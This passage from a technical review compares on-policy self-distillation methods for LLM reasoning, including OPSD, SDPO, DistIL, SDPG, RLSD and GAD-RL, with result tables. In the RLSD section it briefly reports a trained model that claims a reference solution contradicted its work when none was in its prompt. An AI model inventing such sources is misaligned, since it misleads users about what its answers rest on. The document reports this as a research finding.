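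| OPSD, at step 100 | 42.5% | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| OPSD, best scores in 100 steps | 43.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |

OPSD used one response of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. OPSD clearly outperformed GRPO with the smallest model. With the two larger models, its lead depends on choosing the best checkpoint separately for each competition, and at step 100 it was slightly behind GRPO's best scores. Longer training could make accuracy collapse. The reduction in computation is also smaller than the reduction in tokens. Robert and Qader cite a measurement with equal budgets in which one OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and one GRPO step took 11.2.

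Zhao and colleagues expect the method to fail on problems so difficult that the model cannot follow the solution. It is also unclear whether the solution contributes anything at all, because the self-teacher differed from the student in a second way. The researchers turned on Qwen3's *thinking mode*, in which the model reasons at length before answering, for the self-teacher but not for the student.

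Adhinarta and colleagues tested the two differences separately. They gave the self-teacher the correct solution, no solution, or the solution to a different problem, and trained Qwen3-8B four times in each condition. The table shows the student's average accuracy on the same three competitions, with its thinking mode on or off during the test.

| Self-teacher | Student's thinking on | Student's thinking off |
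|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 63.1% | 19.3% |
| Thinking on, correct solution | 65.0% | 33.1% |
| Thinking on, no solution | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| Thinking on, wrong problem's solution | 65.1% | 33.2% |
| Thinking off, correct solution | 64.6% | 19.5% |
| Thinking off, no solution | 64.5% | 20.4% |

The large gains came from the self-teacher's thinking mode. Giving the self-teacher the correct solution made no measurable difference with thinking on, and with thinking off, the student learned more when the self-teacher had no solution. Students often began to reason at length even with thinking mode off, and some wrote the marker that ends a block of thinking when no block was open. Self-distillation added 3.6 points for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, while distilling from a separate Olmo model trained to think added 13.8.

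In these experiments, OPSD therefore mostly transferred a behavior the model already had in another mode. Including the full solution in the self-teacher's prompt barely changed its predictions for the student's text.

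## Whether the self-teacher can tell good reasoning from bad

Self-distillation assumes that a model can grade its own reasoning once it has seen the answer. The self-teacher predicts the attempt token by token with the solution in its prompt, and training penalizes any token that the solution makes less likely. The assumption is plausible, since students who read a worked solution after an exam can often find the line where they went wrong, but the self-teacher does not search the attempt for mistakes as they do.

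In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (October 2026), Qiu and Agarwal checked this assumption step by step on mathematics problems, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. As in OPSD, the self-teacher was a frozen copy of the starting model that was given a worked solution.

### Using a solution and finding an error

The self-teacher could use the solution. On problems that a model had failed in all 12 attempts, its accuracy in new attempts was at most 3% when it saw only the problem and between 41% and 64% when it also saw the solution. Part of the improvement came from copying. In a blind check, a third of the improved answers closely reproduced the supplied solution, and fewer than half stood on their own as derivations.

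The solution also helped the model recover from mistakes. For each model size, Qiu and Agarwal took 50 faulty attempts, cut each off just after its first error, and had the self-teacher finish it four times. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 located the errors and judged the endings. The table shows how often the self-teacher repaired or abandoned the error and reached a valid solution.

| Self-teacher's prompt | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
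|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 48.5% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Problem and another problem's solution | 41.5% | 51.0% | 53.5% |
| Problem and its own solution | 74.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

Supplying the correct solution raised recovery by 22.5 to 26.0 points. But a model can recover by solving the problem again from the supplied solution, without identifying the error in the attempt. Qiu and Agarwal therefore cut 200 attempts per model size at two points, before and after the first error, and asked the self-teacher whether the reasoning so far was correct.

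With the solution in its prompt, the self-teacher flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the erroneous versions. The two larger models flagged fewer with the solution than without it. The self-teacher judged both versions of an attempt correctly in 6.5% to 13.0% of cases. These figures are somewhat too low, because between 3% and 21% of the responses were unreadable and counted as wrong, but they are still far below the recovery rates. Self-distillation uses token scores rather than verdicts in words, so the token scores need their own test.

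### Do the token scores favour correct reasoning?

If the self-teacher can tell good reasoning from bad, its predictions should differ more from the student's on incorrect attempts than on correct ones. Qiu and Agarwal measured this divergence over 512 tokens of each attempt and calculated how often a random incorrect attempt had a larger divergence than a random correct one. In most settings, the result was close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Adding the solution did not reliably improve it. By comparison, the reward model in the HERO experiments, which used different data, ranked a random pass above a random fail 79% of the time on average.

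An average over 512 tokens could hide a useful signal at a few important tokens, so in another test the student wrote four short continuations from a point just before a known error. The researchers picked one continuation by the student's probabilities and one by the self-teacher's advantage, then measured how often each led to a correct answer. The self-teacher's choice was 5.7 points better with the smallest model, the only difference larger than the noise. It was 0.7 points better with the middle model and 1.2 points worse with the largest.

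Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, measured whether the solution changed a model's predictions more after errors than after sound reasoning. Strong language models marked the faulty sentences in rollouts by Qwen3-1.7B and two Olmo-3 models. The researchers then compared the 20 tokens after the first faulty sentence with similar stretches after sound sentences in the same rollout. On hard mathematics problems, the solution changed Qwen3-1.7B's predictions by only 0.07 standard deviations more after an error than after sound sentences. It also made the student's continuation of the error slightly more probable. The solution did not both concentrate the change at the errors and make the faulty text clearly less probable in any combination of model and task.

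The self-teacher sometimes prefers a better token than the student does. At 135 branching points with Qwen3-4B, Qiu and Agarwal estimate that choosing between the two models' preferred tokens with hindsight would have raised success by 11.3 points. But a critic that had to choose without hindsight did no better than guessing, so the difficulty is knowing when to trust the self-teacher.

### Teaching without the solution

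Students can still improve under such a self-teacher. Adhinarta and colleagues had traced OPSD's large gains to the self-teacher's thinking mode, and Qiu and Agarwal found the same with the two larger models. They named the effect *reasoning arbitrage*.

In one experiment, students with thinking mode off learned from a self-teacher with thinking mode on, then were tested on five mathematics competitions. After 100 steps, students whose self-teacher had seen only the problem scored higher than those whose self-teacher had also seen the solution. The differences were 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points in order of model size, and only the first was within the noise. At step 20, the students whose self-teacher had seen the solution had been ahead by one or two points.

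The solution's effect is easiest to isolate when teacher and student both use thinking mode, because without the solution they are the same model with the same prompt and the student has nothing to learn. With the solution, 100 steps of standard OPSD left the student 1.9 to 3.6 points below the starting model. Sixteen passes over a small set of problems raised accuracy on those problems by 2.8 to 7.4 points, so the student learned something from the solutions, but mostly about the problems it practised on.

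A small pilot tested whether students could learn to repair errors. The self-teacher wrote corrections to faulty attempts, a verifier checked them, and the student trained on them in place of some or all of its OPSD updates. Students became better at predicting corrections for new problems, but they recovered from errors less often than students trained with standard OPSD. Training only on corrections lowered Qwen3-4B's competition average by 7.3 points. The recovery test had only 20 to 25 questions, and the starting models already answered about 90% of them correctly, so it could hardly have shown an improvement.

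### What a token score measures

The weak link between token scores and correctness follows from what the score is. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, assume that the model's predictions with and without the feedback f fit together as parts of one consistent probability distribution. Bayes' rule then gives

log [π(yₜ | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)] = log [P(f | x, y₁ … yₜ) / P(f | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)].

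The left side is SDPO's advantage for the student's token. The right side measures how much that token raises the probability of the feedback. Suppose the feedback is a worked solution that factors an equation. If writing "factor" doubles the model's probability for that solution from 1% to 2%, the token scores log 2, or +0.69. If the student completes the square instead, which works equally well, the probability might halve, giving a score of −0.69. Summed over a response, the scores measure the association between the response and this particular solution.

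Some of this association has little to do with the problem. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the self-teacher rewarded `import` and a stock opening phrase about as strongly as the choice of algorithm. Their method, CREDIT, also scores the response with a different problem in the prompt, and subtracts a tenth of each token's resulting log-probability from its advantage. This adds 0.01 to the advantage of a token with a probability of 90% under the other problem, and 0.46 to that of a token with a probability of 1%. Words that would suit any problem are therefore rewarded less relative to words that suit this one.

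CREDIT raised SDPO's average on four science subjects and tool use from 66.0% to 67.0% with Qwen3-8B, and from 63.8% to 68.2% with an Olmo model. Biology accounts for more than half of the Olmo gain, and its scores have a margin of error of more than 11 points. Subtracting half of the log-probability instead of a tenth made results worse. The gains suggest that generic wording was adding noise to the evaluator, at least for the weaker model. But CREDIT does not check whether a step is correct, and a mistake can be as specific to a problem as a good step.

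### Why words of doubt lose probability

The self-teacher is given the solution, so it has little need to write "wait" or "maybe". If the student gives "wait" a probability of 20% and the self-teacher gives it 4%, the token's advantage is log(0.04/0.20), or −1.61, even if the step before it was wrong and the student was right to stop. The student doesn't have the solution, so it needs such words to check its work and change direction.

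Robert and Qader review two 2026 studies that measured how self-distillation can harm reasoning. Kaur and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17% in relative terms but helped models tuned to follow instructions. The trained models reached fewer points at which their reasoning could change direction. Full solutions helped when responses had to be short but hurt when the model could reason at length. Kim and colleagues found that self-teachers with more information expressed less uncertainty, and that their students did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

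*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in Qwen3 models with thinking mode off. Training Qwen3-1.7B to match a self-teacher that saw the solution shortened its responses from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens and lowered its AIME 2024 accuracy from 14.8% to about 9.4%. With OPSD's limit on how much one vocabulary entry can add to the loss, responses grew longer and accuracy rose. The student also moved further from the self-teacher, although the loss was meant to bring them closer.

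The limit can reverse the direction of training. The table applies a limit of 0.05 to the three-token example from the section on external teachers.

| Token | Student | Teacher | Contribution to forward KL | Push without limit | Push with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.22 | −0.40 | +0.02 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.59 | +0.40 | −0.09 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | +0.07 |

Token B's contribution exceeds the limit, so the loss treats it as a constant and no longer rewards raising B's probability. The remaining terms shift probability to A and C, and B becomes less likely even though the teacher prefers it. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) found that a limit of 0.05 removed at least 94% of the positive contributions in their runs. He et al. used a limit of 0.0000001, so their runs are an extreme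 case.

He and colleagues then trained students to move away from the self-teacher. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 23.1% to 67.1%, and a version whose self-teacher saw a solution to an unrelated problem reached 60.4%. In the strongest version, responses grew until all of them hit the 32,000-token limit, and accuracy fell to zero. The experiments used one random seed and 30 test problems. The method may also have done little more than restore the long reasoning that these models already produce in thinking mode. Still, if the self-teacher's value lies in knowing the answer, such gains from an irrelevant solution are hard to explain.

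### What the student cannot imitate

Even a self-teacher that always made good choices could be a poor example to copy, because its choices depend on information the student lacks. Researchers who train robots to imitate better-informed experts call this problem the *imitation gap*.

Suppose half the problems in a set need substitution and half need factoring, and the student cannot tell from the question which method a problem needs. It could find out by testing both methods briefly. The self-teacher has read the solution, so it nearly always starts with the right method.

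| First move | Self-teacher, substitution problem | Self-teacher, factoring problem | Best match for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 90% | 5% | 47.5% |
| Factoring | 5% | 90% | 47.5% |
| Test both | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Hossain and colleagues prove that under the forward KL the best student is the average of the self-teachers, as in the last column. The remaining loss equals the mutual information between the self-teacher's choice and the hidden solution, which is 0.46 here, and further training cannot remove it. The student commits to one method almost at once and picks the wrong one about half the time. If it tested both methods on 40% of problems before training, it no longer does so afterwards. On the training problems, the student can avoid this loss by memorising which method each one needs, but that does not help with new problems.

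Hossain and colleagues also measured where the self-teacher relies most on the solution. They cut off Qwen3-1.7B's rollouts at various points and let the model continue with and without the solution. From failed rollouts, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. From successful rollouts, the figures were 99% and 95%. About 72% of the rollouts in their OPSD run never reached a correct answer, mostly because they hit the length limit. Most of the training signal therefore came from text on which the student was least able to match its teacher.

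### The dispute over forgetting

Training a model on its own text might protect its other abilities, because the text stays close to what the model already writes. Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on tasks held out of training and reported that it balanced learning the new task with keeping old skills better than GRPO did.

By contrast, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found, according to Robert and Qader, that a model trained with SDPO on several tasks in sequence specialised quickly and then collapsed, while GRPO-style sparse rewards preserved more of what the model had already learned. Distilling full reasoning helped on tasks with short answers, such as tool use, but hurt on mathematics and science. Adhinarta and colleagues similarly saw performance on other tasks fall after SDPO training on a single science.

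The length of training may explain part of the disagreement, since a single run gives the model less time to drift than a series of tasks. SDPO's self-teacher also does little to prevent forgetting. In the moving-average version, it follows the student, so it gradually loses any skill the student loses. Thinking Machines Lab restored lost skills with a fixed copy of the original model, which retains them.

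Self-distillation can also narrow a model's range without lowering its average score. Robert and Qader cite measurements on Qwen3-8B in which accuracy with one attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the share of problems solved within 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

### A better teacher and a worse update

In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) assume that the self-teacher earns a higher average reward than the student, and show that updating the student towards it can still make the student worse.

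Their example has three possible responses. The table shows the student, the teacher, and the student after one small idealised step under each of two losses.

| Response | Reward | Student | Teacher | After a reverse-KL step | After a forward cross-entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | 55.2% | 51.5% |
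| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The reverse KL, which SDPO used for programming, penalises the mediocre response heavily because the student writes it nine times as often as the teacher. Most of the probability removed from that response goes to the bad response, which was already common, so the average reward falls even though the teacher is better overall. If the student went on to match the teacher exactly, its average reward would still end at 0.325, so the example shows only that the average reward can fall partway through training.

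The second failure is that SDPO and OPSD compare teacher and student at each token but ignore how that token affects later disagreement. In Agrawal and colleagues' example, the student first chooses between a, b and c, and disagrees with its teacher only on what follows a. Token-by-token training leaves the probability of each choice at 1/3. Counting later disagreement lowers the probability of a to 1/5 and raises b and c to 2/5 each. Only b earns a reward of 1, so the average reward rises from 1/3 to 2/5. If only a earned the reward, the same change would lower the average to 1/5, so avoiding disagreement with the teacher helps only if the disagreement is a sign of bad reasoning.

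Their method, DistIL, replaces the reverse KL with the forward cross-entropy,

−Σᵥ π_T(v | h) log π(v | h),

where h is the prompt plus the text so far, and adds a term that charges each token for the cross-entropy at later positions. A small step under the first part moves the student straight towards the teacher, as in the last column of the table, so a better teacher means a better student. The proof assumes that the student is able to move in the teacher's direction, which the imitation gap can prevent on new problems. It also holds the visited text fixed, so it does not cover the term for later tokens.

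For fixed text, the forward cross-entropy differs from the forward KL only by the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot change. The first part of DistIL therefore gives the same update as OPSD's forward KL without the limit. That loss shortened reasoning in He and colleagues' experiments. DistIL's term for later tokens includes the teacher's entropy, so it discourages text that leads to positions where the teacher is uncertain. This could penalise exploration even when student and teacher agree perfectly.

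DistIL did better than SDPO after five hours of training on four sciences. Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL and 73.0% with SDPO, and an Olmo model averaged 71.9% and 68.8%, respectively. On materials science, the term for later tokens improved results, whereas Thinking Machines Lab had found no benefit from such a term with an external teacher.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 738 mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. The model learned nothing from them with GRPO. DistIL, with the solutions in the self-teacher's prompt, raised its AIME 2025 accuracy from 50.3% to 55.3%, compared with 51.5% for OPSD. The model has no thinking mode, so switching modes cannot explain the gain. But the researchers report the best checkpoint, and they did not train with a self-teacher that lacked the solutions, so the gain does not show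 how much the solutions contributed.

### Removing what the solution alone predicts

Qiu and Agarwal's audit found many problems, but it also provides the clearest evidence that solutions can help. They tested Purified OPSD, another group's method that changes the student's target. It discounts the part of the self-teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone, and anchors the target to what the starting model predicts when given only the problem.

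With thinking mode on for both teacher and student, Purified OPSD ended 0.7 to 1.9 points above the starting Qwen3 models after 100 steps, while standard OPSD ended below them. A version for Olmo-3-7B-Think changed only the target, not the loss. The purified target reached 58.5%, compared with 52.4% for the ordinary one and 55.8% before training, and it beat the ordinary one with all three random seeds. On programming problems, it beat standard OPSD by 4.5 and 6.6 points on two benchmarks.

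These gains are modest, but a change of thinking mode cannot explain them. The self-teacher's scores therefore contain some useful information about the problem, mixed with a larger amount that reflects the presence of the solution.

### Writing a critique before scoring

Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error takes a search, which a model cannot do while it is only predicting someone else's next token. They therefore had a language model read the problem, the solution and the student's attempt, and write a short critique that quoted each faulty sentence and explained what was wrong. The self-teacher then scored the attempt with the critique, instead of the solution, in its prompt.

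The table shows how the self-teacher responded to errors on the hard mathematics problems, in the same units as before. A useful evaluator should have a positive value for the change in its predictions and a negative value for the probability of the faulty text.

| In the self-teacher's prompt | Qwen3-1.7B, change | Qwen3-1.7B, probability | Olmo-3-32B, change | Olmo-3-32B, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
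| Solution | +0.07 | +0.17 | +0.15 | −0.06 |
| Critique by the same model | +0.18 | −0.07 | +0.40 | −0.42 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.78 | −0.54 | +1.20 | −0.62 |

The quotation mainly determined where the self-teacher reacted, and the explanation determined whether it discouraged the faulty text. Critiques also made words such as "wait" and "but" more likely after an error, whereas a bare solution tends to make them less likely.

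Small models wrote poor critiques. Qwen3-1.7B quoted something within five sentences of a real error in only about 20% of its failed rollouts, compared with roughly 60% for GPT-5.2. In one case, the student concluded that sin(1/z) has a residue of 0 at zero. Its own critique correctly explained that the residue is 1, but quoted the final answer and a line of the critic's instructions instead of the faulty step, so the scoring pass could not match the explanation to the error.

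In a training run on 320 logic puzzles, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct reached 50.9% on larger puzzles with GRPO alone. Adding critiques by GPT-5-mini raised this by 5.5 points. Adding a method in which the self-teacher saw a correct derivation raised it by 5.8 points, which counts against the claim that such scores carry no useful credit. Using both additions together raised it to 60.6%, or 59.3% when the student wrote its own critiques. Writing those critiques took about 6% of each step's time. The critics always had the correct derivation, so these results don't show that a model can find its errors unaided.

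Kara and Ersoy's critiques follow a similar principle and worked better than reference solutions. Robert and Qader explain that the critic copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones, in the student's own style. The self-teacher changed its predictions only at the errors when it was given the critique, whereas a reference solution led it to change them throughout the response, even where the reasoning was right. In both projects, the scoring pass worked well once something else had found the mistake, so the quality of the evaluator depended mostly on the critic.

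### Solutions that nobody checked

If the self-teacher relied on the solution to judge correctness, a wrong solution should harm training. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, tested this with solutions from a larger Qwen model. They chose problems for which the larger model had produced both a correct and an incorrect solution, and trained two 4-billion-parameter students, one on text problems and one on problems with images.

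On text, average accuracy rose by 1.95 points whether the solutions were correct or not. On problems with images, it rose by 3.7 points with correct solutions and 3.0 with incorrect ones. Fine-tuning directly on the expert's solutions to the image problems raised it by 2.1 points with correct solutions and 0.9 with incorrect ones, so errors mattered more when the student had to copy them.

This happened because the self-teacher's scores changed little from one solution to another. The researchers measured the similarity between the directions of the updates, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. On text, two correct solutions to the same problem gave a similarity of 0.89, and a correct and an incorrect one gave 0.86. Replacing only the final answer with a wrong one gave 0.99. The self-teacher apparently responds to a solution's general approach and hardly at all to whether its final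 answer is correct. Solutions to unrelated problems gave 0.63 on text but only 0.34 on problems with images, so the approach did matter there.

Within limits, this saves developers from checking every solution. The incorrect solutions came from problems the expert could also solve, so many were probably near misses. 69% of the student's rollouts reached the 1,024-token limit before an answer appeared, so a wrong final answer had little chance to do harm. A solution with a fundamental mistake in its first line could have a very different effect.

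Hossain and colleagues went further and replaced the solution with the student's own attempts, usually ones that had not passed. They trained only on rollouts that had reached the right answer. On these rollouts, the self-teacher's predictions were almost the same whatever its prompt contained. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three Qwen3 sizes, while the gain from standard OPSD shrank from 3.05 points with the smallest model to 0.14 with the largest. At the smallest size, the thinking-mode format accounted for 55% of the divergence between teacher and student, so these gains may also come more from the format than from any judgement of the reasoning.

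Other work disagrees about which rollouts to use. Robert and Qader cite *Unmasking OPD* (2026), which found that distillation helps mainly on failed rollouts and adds mostly noise once the student is on the right track. Failed rollouts have the most to correct, but the self-teacher also depends most on information the student will never have when it evaluates them.

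## Combining self-distillation with an outcome check

Self-distillation either drops the verifier's reward from the update or uses it only to choose what to show the self-teacher. Many later methods add the reward back to the update, and Hübotter and colleagues give the statistical reason for doing so. GRPO's advantages, when not divided by the standard deviation, are *unbiased*, meaning that, averaged over many rollouts, they push the policy in the direction that raises the verifier's average reward. However, they are coarse. The self-teacher's advantages differ from token to token, but they are *biased*, since following them may not raise the reward.

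"Unbiased" means unbiased only with respect to the verifier's reward, including its mistakes. A method that combines self-distillation with this reward therefore also determines, sometimes implicitly, which signal takes precedence when they disagree about a token and which signal's errors the policy learns.

### Adding the two advantages

The simplest mixture is a weighted sum, which Hübotter and colleagues call SDPO+GRPO:

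A = λ × (GRPO advantage) + (1 − λ) × (self-teacher advantage).

Suppose two of eight attempts pass, and one of the passing attempts contains a "wait" that the self-teacher scores at −1.61, as in the earlier example. The verifier's advantage is +0.75. With λ = 0.9, the value in the paper, the sum is

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × (−1.61) = +0.51.

The word still becomes more probable, though less strongly than under GRPO alone. With λ = 0.5 the sum is −0.43, and training discourages the word even though the answer was right. The balance also shifts with the difficulty of the problem:

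| Passes out of 8 | Verifier's advantage | Sum, λ = 0.9 | Sum, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.88 | +0.63 | −0.37 |
| 2 | +0.75 | +0.51 | −0.43 |
| 4 | +0.50 | +0.29 | −0.55 |
| 7 | +0.13 | −0.05 | −0.74 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.80 |

When the policy nearly always solves a problem, the advantage from the verifier's reward is so small that the self-teacher has more influence on the update, even with a tenth of the weight.

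This conflict is rare in SDPO, because the self-teacher for a passing response is given that same response as the correct solution and seldom lowers the probability of its tokens. The usual conflict there is over a good step in a failed response. With two passes out of eight, a failed response has an advantage of −0.25, and at λ = 0.9 the self-teacher can outweigh it only by giving a token more than 9.5 times the probability the student gave it. This is impossible if the student gave the token more than 10.5%, so most correct steps in failed responses still lose probability. The verifier mostly determines the update unless all responses in a group pass or all fail, in which case the self-teacher alone determines it.

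Hübotter and colleagues found that the mixture did much better than plain SDPO on their programming problems with Qwen3-0.6B, but slightly worse with Qwen3-8B. They reason that the verifier's reward helps a small model because its self-teacher is unreliable, while a stronger model learns better from its self-teacher without such a crude signal. These scores are for the training problems, however. Adhinarta and colleagues found that GRPO did better than SDPO on new problems, so the mixture's ranking might also change on those.

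Both signals also depend on the verifier, so they can share its errors. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) points out that a rollout's passing shows only that its final answer was accepted, and its reasoning may contain detours or mistakes. If the verifier passes a wrong answer, SDPO+GRPO rewards that response directly and may also show it to the self-teacher as the correct solution for the failed responses.

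### Distillation as an added loss

A trainer can also leave GRPO's advantages alone and add the divergence from the self-teacher to the loss. With the reverse KL, whose gradient is itself a policy gradient, this amounts to a weighted sum again. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, use

loss = outcome loss + β × distillation loss + α × penalty for leaving the reference model.

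SDPG applies the distillation loss only to responses with a positive outcome advantage, because the self-teacher can assign high probability to the next token even when the response is heading for a wrong answer. The loss's weight, β, rises to 0.001 over the first 50 of 400 training steps, while the self-teacher's target is still noisy. It then falls steadily to zero, so that the student is not held back by a target that relies on information it will never have.

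For the word "wait" above, SDPG's outcome advantage is +1.73 because SDPG divides by the standard deviation. The self-teacher contributes at most 0.001 × (−1.61), or about −0.002. When the two signals disagree on a passing response, the verifier's therefore almost always outweighs the self-teacher's. On failed responses, the gate removes the self-teacher's signal and leaves only the verifier's. When every response fails, both signals are zero, so the policy can't learn from problems it cannot yet solve, even though learning from them is the main attraction of self-distillation.

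The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 13,900 mathematics problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the solutions for the self-teacher. After 400 steps, the better variant scored 38.0% on AIME 2024 and 32.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 28.0% and 24.2% for GRPO. These gains are large for such a small distillation term, and the gap appeared within the first 50 steps, before β reached its maximum. Small, consistent updates can accumulate, but SDPG also omits clipping and changes the form of the reference penalty, and either change could account for part of the difference.

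### The verifier sets the direction, the self-teacher the size

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, object to any method that lets the self-teacher influence the direction of an update. They trained a model with OPSD and found that it began to cite hidden information. In one answer, it wrote that the reference solution contradicted its calculation, although its prompt contained no reference solution. These mentions became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked in the first 10 to 20 and then declined.

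Their method, RLSD, keeps SDPO's log-ratio for each written token, here called Δₜ, but uses it only to scale the verifier's advantage A:

wₜ = exp(sign(A) × Δₜ)

Aₜ = A × [(1 − λ) + λ × clip(wₜ, 0.8, 1.2)].

The clip function replaces anything below 0.8 with 0.8 and anything above 1.2 with 1.2. The factor in square brackets is always positive, so the self-teacher can never turn a reward into a penalty. With λ at its starting value of 0.5, the factor lies between 0.9 and 1.1. In a group with two passes out of eight, tokens that the self-teacher makes five times less or more probable get these advantages:

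| Verdict | Self-teacher's view | GRPO | RLSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | five times less probable | +1.73 | +1.56 |
| Pass | five times more probable | +1.73 | +1.91 |
| Fail | five times less probable | −0.58 | −0.64 |
| Fail | five times more probable | −0.58 | −0.52 |

In RLSD, the verifier determines the direction of the update even when the self-teacher disagrees, so the policy inherits all of the verifier's false positives and false negatives. A biased self-teacher can only misallocate credit within a response. However, a correct step in a failed response still loses probability, just a little less than its neighbours. Rahman and colleagues' selective advantage goes further by cancelling the update wherever the step verdict disagrees with the outcome. RLSD also provides no learning signal when every response in a group fails, because the advantages are all zero and the self-teacher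 only scales them.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that takes images as well as text, and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 51.5% |
| OPSD | 52.5% |
| SDPO | 52.7% |
| GRPO plus an OPSD loss | 52.9% |
| GRPO | 53.9% |
| RLSD | 56.2% |

RLSD's self-teacher was given only the final answers, while OPSD's was given full solutions from a much larger model. Adding an OPSD loss to GRPO worsened performance, even when the loss weight was tuned. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a difference in scale, since log-ratios are unbounded, unlike outcome advantages. *CEPO* (2026) found that self-distillation alone performed even worse, with OPSD and SDPO scoring below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks.

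RLSD's 2.3-point gain over GRPO is harder to explain. In these experiments λ fell to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, so the last three quarters of the run were plain GRPO. Even at the start, the self-teacher changed each advantage by at most 10%. Shuffling the self-teacher's factors among the tokens of each response would test whether the gain depends on which tokens get which factors or whether some variation in the advantages is enough.

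Liu and colleagues, a separate group, did find a benefit. In their runs with Qwen3-4B, RLSD reached 37.8% on AIME 2024, almost level with SDPG and far above GRPO. But the RLSD policy's entropy fell close to zero by step 250, meaning its responses had lost nearly all their variety. Yang and colleagues had reported that RLSD kept entropy higher than GRPO did over 200 steps.

### Fading the teacher out as the reward rises

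SDPG and RLSD reduce the teacher's influence on a fixed schedule, as the video editors did with their process reward. In *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead tie that influence to the student's reward on each input. They trained small models to transcribe images of pages containing deliberate misspellings, which such models tend to correct silently. The teacher started from the same base model but had extra training on 200,000 transcription tasks. It received the reference text in place of the image.

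The researchers first measured how useful this frozen teacher would be at different stages of a GRPO run. On tokens of misspelled words that the student had transcribed correctly, the teacher's top-ranked token was wrong 9.5% of the time at step 100, 32.9% at step 200 and 42.9% at step 300. Part of this rise may come from selection, since the student gets harder words right as it improves, and the teacher may get those same words wrong. Either way, the teacher's signal at those positions is bad for training.

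Their method, GAD-RL, adds a distillation loss to GRPO with the weight 0.005 × g × f(R̄). The gate g is zero if any response in the group earns a reward of at least 0.95, and one otherwise. R̄ is the group's mean reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and

f(R̄) = (e^(−κR̄) − e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)).

The factor falls from 1 at a mean reward of zero to 0 at a mean reward of one. The paper reports a factor of 1.83% at a mean of 0.9, which corresponds to κ = 3. With this κ, the factor is 44% at a mean of 0.25 and 18% at 0.5.

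GAD-RL gives its distillation loss a weight of only 0.005, but because the loss is a forward KL, it can still outweigh the outcome reward where the student is confident and the teacher disagrees. Suppose the student gives a wrong character a probability of 99.9% and the right one 0.1%, while the teacher gives the right one 90%. If a response with the wrong character has an outcome advantage of +1, GRPO pushes the right character's logit down by 0.001, and the forward KL pushes it up by 0.005 × 0.899, or about 0.0045. GAD-RL therefore also multiplies the distillation loss at each position by the student's probability for the teacher's first choice, here 0.001, so the outcome reward has the larger effect. This protects the student from a mistaken teacher, but also blocks good corrections that the student considers very unlikely. Distillation alone determines the update only when all responses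 earn the same reward and that reward is below 0.95.

The table shows the share of misspelled words that Qwen3.5-2B transcribed faithfully on CHAOS-Bench, a set of 500 page images.

| Training | Recall |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 51.5% |
| With a fixed distillation weight | 55.5% |
| With a weight that falls steadily over training | 56.9% |
| With distillation only on responses with rewards below 0.5 | 57.8% |
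| GAD-RL | 59.9% |
| GAD-RL without the gate | 59.3% |
| GAD-RL without the factor f | 54.1% |
| GAD-RL without the student-probability factor | 56.0% |

The gradual reduction matters much more than the gate, probably because f has removed most of the teacher's influence by the time a response reaches 0.95. With a second model, Qwen3-VL-2B, a fixed weight lowered recall from 52.6% to 41.7%, while GAD-RL raised it to 56.4%.

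Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since halving the fixed weight gave 50.1%, worse than no distillation, while the full weight appeared to help by four points. The teacher's extra training mattered. With the untrained base model as a self-teacher, GAD-RL reached only 54.4%, even though the self-teacher had the correct transcription in its prompt. The self-teacher lowered the probability of wrong tokens by more than ten points in 20.5% of cases, compared with 69.6% for the trained teacher.

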